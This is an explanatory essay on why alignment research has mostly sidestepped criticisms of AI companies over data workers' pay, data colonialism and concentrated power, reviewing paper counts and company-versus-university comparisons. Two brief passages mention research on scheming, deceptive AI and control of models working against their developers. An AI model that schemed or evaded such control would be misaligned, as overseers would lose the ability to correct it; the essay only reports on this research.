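# Why alignment research left criticism of AI companies largely aside: the institutional explanations

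## What is the criticism of AI companies, and what is alignment research?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals or values that people intend for them, and of checking that they do. Much of it happens inside AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These firms also face criticism that has little to do with how their models behave. Critics accuse them of exploiting the workers who prepare training data, taking data and culture from the public without fair return, and concentrating economic and political power.

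A field's uptake of such criticism is how it responds: researchers may ignore the criticism, mention it, hand it to others, study it or change their own practice. Critics of alignment research say it has mostly sidestepped the three charges. If they are right, one reason may be that companies and funders attract people who already care more about other problems (selection). Researchers may also choose not to criticise an employer, funder or ally, even though nobody has told them to keep quiet (self-restraint). Or the field's definitions and methods may leave no place for the charges, regardless of who pays the researchers.

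### Alignment in practice

Alignment research is usually defined by its aim, which *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values". The survey divides the work into forward alignment, which trains systems to behave this way, and backward alignment, which gathers evidence about whether they do and governs them accordingly. Intentions and values can differ, however. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper, points out that doing what the user intends may not be enough, because a very fast system would have to act well in situations for which nobody had formed an intention. The paper discusses these different goals mainly for the case of one person and one AI agent, a simplification that recurs in the technical work.

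The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes the process. A company starts with a base model that has learned to continue text from a very large collection written by millions of people, much of it from the web. The base model produces answers, and human raters compare them, often two at a time, and mark the one they prefer. From these choices the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how a rater would score any given answer. The company then adjusts the base model so that its answers score well. Formally, it looks for the settings that maximise the expected value of r(x) + λ, where x is an answer, r(x) its score, and λ a term that typically penalises the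 model for drifting too far from where it began.

The raters are data workers, whom a company or its contractor pays to label, rate or write training material. OpenAI reported that about half of its raters for one early project were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34. It had chosen them partly for how well they agreed with its researchers' judgements. The formal account represents them all as a single human whose wishes fit a reward function.

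*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that researchers were turning from human annotators to synthetic data and to models that judge other models. Training after the first stage still takes a lot of human labour, but a description of RLHF from 2023 no longer covers everything companies do.

### Labour, data and power

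A well-known case behind the labour criticism comes from Kenya. OpenAI needed labelled examples of violent, hateful and sexual text to train a detector that would filter such material out of ChatGPT. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of snippets to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time magazine investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the roughly three dozen workers. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail, and all four interviewees said the job had scarred them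 mentally.

Both firms disputed parts of this. OpenAI confirmed the Kenyan work but said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Sama put wages at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, which still leaves the lowest wage under $2. It said the workload was 70 passages a shift, not the 150 to 250 that employees had described, and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

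The labels were used in a filter, not as the paired comparisons of RLHF. But this was still safety work. OpenAI's spokesperson called sorting harmful material a necessary step towards keeping it out of training data. Critics call the same labour that made ChatGPT safer for its users exploitative. Ending the contract also had drawbacks for the workers. When Sama cancelled it in February 2022, eight months early, most of them moved to jobs without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and others lost their jobs.

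Data colonialism, the second charge, is the thesis that taking data from people and cultures for profit continues colonial patterns of extraction. The media scholars Couldry and Mejias (2018) applied it to big data in *Data colonialism*, well before ChatGPT, and restated it in an interview with Anna D’Alton about their later book *Data Grab*. They argue that companies now seize the flow of daily life in the form of data, much as colonial powers seized land, resources and labour. They do not claim an exact match, and they grant that the brutality differs. But in their view, companies still treat a resource as cheap, abundant and without an owner, so that whoever has the means to refine it may take it. They see the same thinking in the promise that more data will make AI smarter, and so better at solving everyone's problems.

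Mohamed, Png and Isaac, two of whom worked at DeepMind, extended the argument to algorithms in *Decolonial AI* (2020). They use the term "algorithmic coloniality", where "coloniality" means the power relations that outlast colonial rule. One of their cases is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested its tools in the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. They call this "ethics dumping", which means doing abroad what the law or public opinion would stop a firm from doing at home. They also count data labelling as a form of extraction, though they call the matter complicated because the work brings income and flexible hours as well as low pay and little protection.

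Cambridge Analytica did not build general models, so the case illustrates the pattern but is not evidence against today's AI companies. Their closest equivalent is the collection of text and images for training. A writer in the Green European Journal applies the thesis this way, describing generative AI as a tool of dispossession that takes creative work without consent and encloses it as property. Companies have trained models on people's writing without asking them, but calling this colonialism is an interpretation. Someone could accept the fact, think it unfair, and still reject the comparison.

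The AI Now Institute, an American research institute that campaigns against the dominance of large technology firms, makes the third charge at length in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. *Artificial Power* argues that if models improve mainly by growing, progress depends on data, computing power and money, and the firms that already own these decide who can compete. Its central example is OpenAI, which in 2023 looked like one of several challengers to the established giants, along with Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection. Two years later the institute counted six main players: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The claim that little had changed rests on how the two surviving challengers were financed, since Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic.

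The institute also accuses the industry of using the promise of human-level AI to win subsidies and public contracts and to fend off regulation. Yet it regards the industry's power as inflated and open to challenge. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion at the time but was losing billions of dollars a year.

### The company and the model

Criticism of a model's values differs from criticism of the company that made it. In the 2023 essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Jessica Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One model produced "Mei Ling" and the other "Mei Chen", and both described her as shy, studious and diligent. An objection to this stereotype is a criticism of the model, and further training might remove the stereotype. Training a model would not resolve a criticism of the company, such as one about low wages in Nairobi.

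Even if ChatGPT's filter had worked perfectly and the model had followed every instruction as its users meant it, the people who labelled descriptions of abuse would still have earned $1.32 an hour. The writers whose text went into the base model would be no better off, and OpenAI would probably have gained power, since a more obedient product is easier to sell. The AI Now Institute similarly separates the product from the company when it asks readers to stop debating whether ChatGPT is useful and to ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society.

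The distinction between alignment research and criticism of AI companies is less clear when it comes to raters. Who they are affects which values the model learns, so their selection is a question for alignment research by any definition, while the terms on which they work are a question about the company. Casper and colleagues discuss pay because it affects the data, since raters paid per example have a reason to cut corners. A researcher can thus sensibly write about raters' pay without asking whether it is fair.

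### Two communities and a movement

Much alignment research comes from the AI safety community, which consists of researchers, funders and organisations concerned mainly with severe risks from advanced AI. They mainly fear that a system more capable than people might pursue the wrong goal and escape correction. According to Smart and colleagues, the outcomes members discuss range from unauthorised financial transactions and the takeover of power grids to the death of most or all of humanity. Members disagree about the companies. Dai notes that many people who worry about extinction object strongly to the methods of OpenAI and Anthropic, including their attention to products. Not everyone who works on alignment is a member, since companies also use RLHF simply to make a chatbot that people want to use.

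The AI ethics community is concerned mainly with discrimination, accountability and other social harms of AI systems already in use. Mohamed and colleagues describe a typical case, in which American health systems used an algorithm to select patients for extra care. The algorithm used past spending on a patient as a measure of medical need. Because less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it selected Black patients less often. Researchers in AI ethics have also examined face recognition, predictive policing and hiring tools. Most of the problems they study are faults in the systems, which even a company with exemplary labour practices could produce. Criticism of AI companies overlaps with AI ethics, and often comes from the same people, but each covers some issues that the other does not.

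Effective altruism is a movement that ranks causes by how much good a unit of effort can do. Very large problems that few people work on rank high, and many effective altruists have concluded that catastrophe from AI is one of them. The movement has become a large source of money and people for AI safety. Its careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed technical alignment work as the path with the greatest impact when Dai wrote.

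### "The Artificiality of Alignment"

By 2023 critics were making the same charges against alignment research itself. An article that year in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, argued that safe AI would require attention to exploitative labour, misappropriated data and the entrenched companies that stand to benefit. It also argued that talk of alignment presents those companies as protecting the public from rogue AI, when they also make systems that may do harm.

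Dai, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, quoted two definitions of alignment. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an aligned system is one that serves what "the people building them are seeking to achieve". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had defined the goal in 2018 as an AI that tries to do what a human wants it to do. Dai argued that the people building these systems were, in practice, private companies with products to sell. Defining alignment this way takes the builder's aims as given, so research that succeeds by that definition can show that a model serves those aims but not that the aims are good.

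Her second argument, about method, is that alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models towards answers that people find helpful, harmless and honest, which are the qualities of a good chatbot. She remarked that focus groups had been collecting human feedback for product designers long before RLHF, and found it too much of a coincidence that the main lines of research suited the companies' business so well.

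This is weaker than the argument from definitions. A technique that makes a model do what people ask will please customers whatever led researchers to it, so we cannot infer from its appeal to customers whether money steered the research. Dai thought that most people at OpenAI were sincere, and she did not want anyone to give up alignment research. She worried, as many in the AI safety community do, that the market would pull it away from preventing serious harm, including catastrophe. Of the three charges, her essay addresses only power. She points out that OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement, but she does not discuss the raters' wages.

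## How much of the criticism did alignment research take up?

Dai and the other critics of 2023 argued from examples and did not count papers, so the claim that alignment research sidestepped the three charges still needs testing. Researchers can also respond to a criticism in many ways without acting on it. On labour, at least, the responses found in alignment papers range from not mentioning the issue to paying workers decent wages.

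### From silence to better pay

Researchers ignore a criticism when they have an occasion to respond and say nothing, as Google did in its report on its first Gemma models. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the report for information about human feedback and found little more than a statement that Google had collected pairs of preferences from human raters. Google did not say who the raters were, how it had hired them or how many comparisons they had made. In its report on the related Gemini models, Google assured readers that data collection met the company's own best practices.

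Other researchers mention their annotators in an appendix. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on reward models, states that annotators received "competitive, adequate compensation aligned with local labor costs". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper on a public dataset of human preferences, names the fair-pay standards that its vendor Scale AI follows and mentions a hotline for complaints. Neither paper gives a wage in these statements, so readers cannot judge whether the pay was fair. The HelpSteer3 researchers removed violent and illegal material before the annotators started, but the Kenyan workers could not have been protected in this way because their job was to label such material.

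Sometimes researchers have no direct contact with their crowd workers. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset for teaching models to avoid harmful answers, describes the workers' pay as equitable, but only a vendor called AIJet dealt with them directly.

Researchers may have written some of these statements in answer to questions on a form. The submission checklist in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) includes a question on whether papers that use crowd workers report their pay. The researchers answered "N/A" because models had done all the judging in their experiments. That answer is accurate, and it will become more common as models replace human raters. But Casper and colleagues point out that models that give feedback learned from material people produced. The labour has therefore moved to an earlier stage that the form does not cover.

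Casper and colleagues also provide the clearest case of researchers leaving a criticism for others to address. Near the end of their long survey of RLHF's flaws, they cite the Kenyan workers' low pay and the emotional demands of the job. They add that very profitable AI could concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. They write that these are problems "which governance and industry should work to address". They assign researchers one duty, which is not to choose human subjects simply because they are available or cheap.

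They thus take two of the three charges seriously and leave most of the work to others. This is reasonable for a paper on technical flaws, and only a company or a government can raise a company's wages. But it also leaves gaps in what the paper recommends. Casper and colleagues list what companies should disclose about RLHF, including how they selected and trained raters and how they checked the quality of the ratings, but not what the raters earned. The list includes the data that went into the base model, but only to reveal biases, not to establish whether anyone consented. None of the 32 authors gave an AI company as an affiliation, so company employees are not the only ones who leave these questions out.

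Alignment researchers have also studied data workers, though seldom as critics would. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats their pay as a moral-hazard problem. Annotators have to put in the effort, but the company cannot directly see how good their work is. The aim is to get reliable judgements, and a payment scheme could achieve that without being fair to the annotators.

*Label from Somewhere* (2026) comes closer to the labour criticism. The research team, which combines feminist design scholarship with computer science, asked crowd workers to reflect on how their social position and experience shaped their answers, then interviewed some of them. The researchers admit that their own study reproduced the power imbalances of crowd work, where anonymous platforms hide the people who do it. Their main recommendation is still about the data: developers should treat each label as a claim by someone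 in a particular position and record where it came from.

The best example of changed practice is *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of human judgements on conversations that mix text and images. Researchers at Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology employed 30 full-time workers, who had an eight-hour day and free weekends. The researchers estimate the average wage at between $8.56 and $10.23 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum of $3.66. They present the pay as recognition of the workers' contribution, not as an answer to critics, so we cannot say that the criticism caused it, but the project does show that alignment researchers can publish their workers' wages and pay well above the minimum.

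The same project did less to address criticism about data. About 23% of its starting material came from the web, from sites such as WikiHow and Pinterest, and Chen and colleagues state that they obtained it legally. That would not satisfy Couldry and Mejias, who object that companies treat such material as free to take. A single paper can therefore answer much of the criticism about labour but very little of the criticism about data colonialism.

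### What companies disclose about data workers

Researchers outside the companies can study wages only if someone reveals them. Chalkidis read about three years of public documents on six series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He looked for answers to ten questions about each series, such as who chose the aims of alignment and how the company hired its annotators, and graded each answer from 0 for no information to 4 for a complete account.

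Most of the detail about data workers came from 2022 and 2023. In 2022 OpenAI described about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, and gave their ages, education and location. Chalkidis found nothing further on the subject for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic at first described its American crowd workers in similar detail. By the time of Claude 3, in 2024, it wrote that outside platforms were "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". OpenAI had said much the same about Sama, so companies also pass on responsibility for these workers, in their case to vendors.

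Chalkidis offers three fairly innocent reasons for the decline. Companies now write mostly about new abilities such as reasoning, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and models generate more of the training data. He still calls the result "labor obfuscation", because journalists kept reporting on outsourced data work around the world while the companies' documents left it out. We can't tell from that omission whether working conditions got better or worse. Chalkidis is plainly sympathetic to the workers, but none of his ten questions is about their pay.

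The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic score of what AI companies disclose, does cover data workers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including one on data workers' pay, location and legal protection. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also did worse. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), of the developers that disclosed using outside data workers, only Stability AI, which makes image generators, also disclosed their wages.

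Secrecy on this scale could by itself explain some of the missing research, because an academic who wanted to compare raters' wages at the leading companies would have had almost no data. But secrecy cannot explain why Casper and colleagues left pay off their list of things to disclose.

### A count of 69,290 papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) report the largest count of what safety research contains. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats one kind of man, white and bourgeois, as representing all of humanity. They predicted that, if she is right, AI safety research would leave out harm to Black people. They stated in advance which results would count against them, such as a rise in papers on race at the technical conferences where safety research was growing.

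The study used the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing and supplied more than 97% of the papers. The other three cover ethics and society. A language model sorted each paper by its main focus into one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Its instructions defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, including discrimination, loss of privacy and the unjust distribution of burdens.

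This first pass kept 8,374 papers on safety or ethics. A second pass, with longer instructions, dropped papers that mentioned safety or ethics only as a side note, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded each paper's topic and methods, and whether the abstract mentioned race or harm to people.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different developer relabel samples of the abstracts. The two models agreed 85% of the time on whether an abstract mentioned social harm. One author then read the abstracts where the models disagreed on any important label, and agreed with the study's model in 96 of 131 cases. The figures are therefore approximate, but errors of this size would not close the widest gaps in the study.

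The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, when it overtook the number of ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in one sentence, compared with 78% of ethics papers. References to "harmful content" or to catastrophe did not count. The share of safety papers mentioning such harm hardly changed as the field grew. It was 2% for work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and 17% for work on alignment training. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Nearly all the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and about 1% studied people.

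Silva and Oduro were also surprised by how little of the research dealt with catastrophe. Only 28 papers, 1.3% of the total, were about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy models. That count probably understates the concern. The table of topics lists each paper only under its primary topic, so a study that looks inside a model for signs of deception could appear under interpretability. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, preprints and company reports. Even so, 72% of the safety papers were about interpretability, attacks that test a model's defences, or alignment training. If concern about catastrophe pushed the three charges aside, it did so mostly through technical topics like these rather than through papers directly about extinction.

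### How definitions shape the count

Silva and Oduro measured race and social harm, which are not the same as underpaid data work, data colonialism or concentrated power. A paper could address any of these three without mentioning race. In addition, the study's definition of safety already excludes most social harms, a problem that affects every count of this kind.

Suppose researchers discover that a safety filter blocks harmless sentences in African American English. The filter is a safety tool, but the finding concerns social bias. The instructions assigned social bias in language models to ethics, unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. The paper would therefore count as ethics, and a search of the safety papers would find little about race. Silva and Oduro found several real papers like this, on toxicity filters and on alignment training itself, that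 described the harm in the language of ethics.

They acknowledge the problem, call part of the pattern "partly true by construction" and rely instead on measures they consider independent of the labels, including how many safety papers mention race at all. But that number still depends on which papers the model classified as safety papers. The wording of the abstracts is better evidence. Of the 254 papers on race in either class, only three used safety vocabulary to describe racial harm. Researchers who study racial harm evidently do not think of it as a safety problem, or do not expect their readers to.

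For labour, the topic definitions alone determine the result. The ethics papers have a topic for labour and data work and another for the Global South and decolonial perspectives, but the safety papers have neither. A paper on raters' pay could therefore count as labour research only if the model classed it as ethics. If the model classed it as safety, it would end up under a topic such as alignment training, so the number of safety papers on labour would be zero however many were written.

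The models read only titles and abstracts, so they would also have missed most of the uptake described so far. Casper and colleagues do not mention the Kenyan workers in their abstract, and Chen and colleagues give the workers' wages in an appendix. As Silva and Oduro say of their own figures, they describe what researchers choose to put forward.

A broader definition of safety changes which research counts as part of the field. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from many of the same conferences and counted robustness and similar work as safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety, Silva and Oduro gave only 27% that label. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed work, found that safety research covers a wide range of risks and disputed the field's reputation for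 being about extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, observes that people often define safety as concerning only or mainly catastrophes, and argues against drawing a sharp line there. Anyone who starts from the catastrophic definition will find that safety researchers neglect wages, but a broad enough definition can remove that finding by counting the people who study wages as safety researchers.

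Keyword searches have a similar weakness, since they find only what the searcher thought to look for. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from leading AI conferences for neglected risks to users' minds. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found 10 on cognitive and mental health. They chose not to search for socioeconomic risks, though they stressed that they did not mean to play these down. As a result, their study provides no data on the three charges, even though it was designed to expose what the field overlooks.

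### The nearest thing to a direct count

Nobody appears to have directly counted how often alignment research took up the three charges. The closest figures are for ethics papers, in Silva and Oduro's study, and they complicate the critics' case. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 58 (1.4%) were mainly about labour and data work, and another 42 took a Global South or decolonial perspective. A further 190 dealt with copyright, consent and the origin of data, which only partly overlap with data colonialism. Neither list of topics had a category for the concentration of power in companies, although risk researchers have one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists power centralization among its standard risks.

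So labour was a rare subject at these conferences, even among researchers who study the social harm of AI. Alignment research may well have given it less attention than AI ethics did, but the difference cannot be as large as 11% against 78%, because so few ethics papers were mainly about labour. An explanation also has to cover why technical AI conferences as a whole publish so little on the subject. Scholars who study companies and work may publish in journals of law, sociology or media studies instead.

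Journalists, too, write relatively little about concentrated power. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort the risks in news coverage of AI. The concentration of power or of AI resources in a few hands accounted for just under 1% of the total, and existential risk for about 3.5%. These figures suggest that low attention to this charge can be explained without a cause specific to alignment research, though they do not excuse alignment researchers, who know more about AI companies than most reporters do.

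The neglect to be explained is only partial. Alignment researchers know about data workers, describe them in appendices and study them where they affect the quality of the data. But they seldom make the fairness of the companies' conduct their research question, and they appear to have done least on data colonialism. Examples can support this pattern but cannot show how common it is. A proper count would need full texts and a definition of alignment research that did not exclude work on labour from the start.

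### What each explanation predicts

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why some risks get more attention than others. Companies must comply with the law, and they want products that customers trust. Some harms are easier to identify in a model's output, and research on some promises quicker progress and publications. Finally, universities tend to follow the companies, which have the money, the computing power and much of the talent. They say that the list rests heavily on their own perception, but it shows how institutional and methodological causes can produce the same result. For example, a researcher who only tests a chatbot's answers will not discover that its raters were underpaid, whether she works for a company or a university.

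Their point about universities also weakens the obvious test of whether employment at AI companies kept the criticism out, which is to compare company papers with papers by outsiders. If academics copy the companies' research agenda, the two groups of papers could look alike even if the companies were the cause. The most useful comparisons are therefore between people who use the same methods but have different employers or funders.

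| Explanation | What we should find if it is the main cause | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Employment at AI companies | Outsiders take up the three charges more often than company researchers | Outsiders who do not depend on the companies leave them out just as often |
| Philanthropic funding | Projects funded by AI safety donors take up less than similar projects with public money | Both kinds of project treat the charges alike |
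| Priority for catastrophic risk | Researchers who rank catastrophe first pass over wages but study concentrated power when it could lead to disaster | Researchers who reject that ranking pass over the same charges |
| Split from AI ethics | Researchers who work with both communities take up more | The same people drop the charges when they write about alignment |
| Definitions and methods | Uptake is low whoever pays, and wages come up mainly where they affect the data | Researchers with the same methods differ by employer or funder |

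## Do company researchers study different harms from outsiders?

If employment at AI companies kept the three charges out of alignment research, researchers who work elsewhere should study them more often. To test this, we first need to know how much of the research company employees do, and the available figures differ widely.

### Where safety researchers work

Three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as safety research based on their titles and abstracts. Of these safety papers, 107 have at least one author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the safety papers.

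The people who made this count also searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found at least one of these names on 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and on 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. They estimate they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would not change the trend. Most people who write safety papers now have no visible tie to an AI company or to the main organisations of the AI safety community, so loyalty to an employer in the industry cannot explain why they leave out data workers' pay.

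Counting only conference papers understates how much research the companies produce, since much of it appears as preprints or on their own websites. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which counted safety articles more broadly, found that Google produced the most, ahead of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

Headcounts also suggest a larger role for the companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The technical figure includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about 15% of the total.

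Readers disputed these figures in the comments. One was surprised that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, and another thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. A third asked why the author had counted Google DeepMind but left out other companies with safety or governance staff. The author agreed to add more, and the non-technical list now includes OpenAI but neither Anthropic nor xAI. He had estimated the figures from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, making what he called "an intuitive guess", and left out employees who work on safety only some of the time.

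A later Bloomberg column, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), gave a much higher rough estimate of the safety staff at the largest companies. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the estimate at roughly 373 people among more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, where the forum post had counted 15. The companies can hardly have hired so many people in a few months, so the two counts must define safety work differently. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) also found that safety teams were a small part of the workforce at five large companies, ranging from under 1% to under 5%.

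Replacing the forum post's figures with Olson's for the same companies raises their share of technical safety researchers from 15% to about 40%. That is probably too high, because her count may include policy staff. But the companies could well employ a large minority of the field while being named on about a tenth of its conference papers. The employment explanation therefore has to cover both the employees and a larger number of outsiders, whom the companies could influence only indirectly.

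### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on technical ways to make large-scale accidents or misuse less likely. Of these, 31 were about human feedback and 19 about interpretability, together more than 60% of the total. The companies had published no papers on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers, and only one that built small examples of deceptive AI for study.

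Delaney and his co-authors explain this pattern by what a company gains from each kind of research. Better human feedback makes a chatbot more useful, and it improves the company's reputation by making the chatbot less likely to insult users. They expected companies to have little reason to study some neglected topics, including risks from several AI systems interacting, and thought that governments, philanthropists or universities might have to pay for this work. If they are right, commercial incentives lead company researchers away from some catastrophic risks as well as from social harms.

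The review's definition excludes papers about wages, so it could not have found any. But the companies' most common topic is human feedback, and people supply the ratings in much of that research, so researchers could easily have discussed pay there. Interpretability and alignment training also rank among the largest topics in Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers from all institutions. This rough comparison suggests that company researchers choose much the same subjects as the rest of the field.

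The companies' vocabulary is less like that of academic ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) searched OpenAI's public writing from December 2015 to July 2025 for "ethics" and its variants, and found them in 16 of 424 web articles (3.8%) and 31 of 180 research publications (17.2%). In 2024 alone, OpenAI's web articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Several of those seven were in an announcement about a new compliance chief, which mentioned his former job title at Uber.

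Outsiders helped write two of the three publications that used the word "ethics" most often. OpenAI's staff wrote the third, a 2019 paper arguing that AI safety needs social scientists. Wilfley and colleagues infer from the two joint publications that working with academics gives OpenAI's researchers more reason to discuss ethics. The evidence for this is thin, because outsiders had co-written 13 of the 30 publications examined closely, and at that rate at least two of the top three would be joint work about 40% of the time by chance. A researcher can study discrimination without using the word "ethics", so these figures are better evidence of how OpenAI presents its research than of which harms it studies.

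### Five companies and six universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between company researchers and outsiders. The team gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, or at six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "alignment", then used a language model to remove papers that only happened to contain them. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight categories.

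Many papers have authors from several institutions, so the team divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper. Counted this way, the universities had 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies had 1,527. Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' papers.

The clearest difference was in ethics and bias, a category that covers discrimination, harm to marginalised groups and unequal treatment by AI systems. Strauss and colleagues report that only university researchers now pay attention to it. That claim is a little too strong, because their chart of paper counts leaves out any category with fewer than ten papers, so a company with nine papers on bias would appear to have none.

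Sorting each paper into only one category may also have widened the gap. The team observes that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, to be corrected in training before release. A company paper on reducing bias through human feedback could therefore count as alignment, while a university paper measuring the same bias in hiring would count as ethics.

Newer evidence also suggests that companies still work on some forms of discrimination, even if they publish little of what academics would call ethics research. Chalkidis and Søgaard compared companies' safety initiatives with papers at leading AI conferences and found discrimination and hate speech among the main topics of both. This category includes offensive output, which companies have a commercial reason to prevent.

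Strauss and his co-authors also searched all the generative-AI papers, not only those on safety, for eight subjects that become important once people use a system. Papers on these subjects made up only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers. The table gives their author-adjusted counts and the rates per 1,000 papers calculated from them.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
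|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Persuasion and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The universities' lead comes almost entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. The lead in medicine is weak evidence of company researchers' loyalty to their employers, since universities often have hospitals and AI companies do not. The difference also predates ChatGPT, since *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that companies paid less attention to health and to ethical and legal questions. Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, presumably because a chatbot that invents facts is a worse product.

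Research on auditing and copyright might embarrass the companies more, but company and university researchers published on these topics at similar rates. There are too few copyright papers for the companies' slightly higher rate to be meaningful. Still, if working for a company were the main reason researchers avoided copyright, universities should have published far more than three papers on it out of 3,578.

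The search method explains part of this near-absence. The team looked for phrases such as "copyright law", "dataset licensing" and "data attribution", so it would have missed a paper that discussed consent in other words. But a better search would probably not show the subject to be common. Silva and Oduro found 190 papers on copyright, consent and the origin of data without using fixed phrases, and these were still fewer than 3 in every 1,000.

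### When outsiders leave out the same subjects

The gap in research on ethics and bias gives the employment explanation some support. University researchers publish on discrimination by AI systems while company researchers have largely stopped, as we would expect if working for a company discouraged such research. But studying discrimination usually means criticising a model, not the company that made it. The comparison therefore shows that researchers' employment is correlated with their research on social harm, but only suggests that it also affects research on the three charges.

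Copyright is closer to criticism of the companies, because it concerns material they took to train their models. Company and university researchers both published almost nothing about it. Employment cannot be the whole reason, since most of the university researchers did not work for the companies. Either the two groups had a cause in common, or different causes led to the same result.

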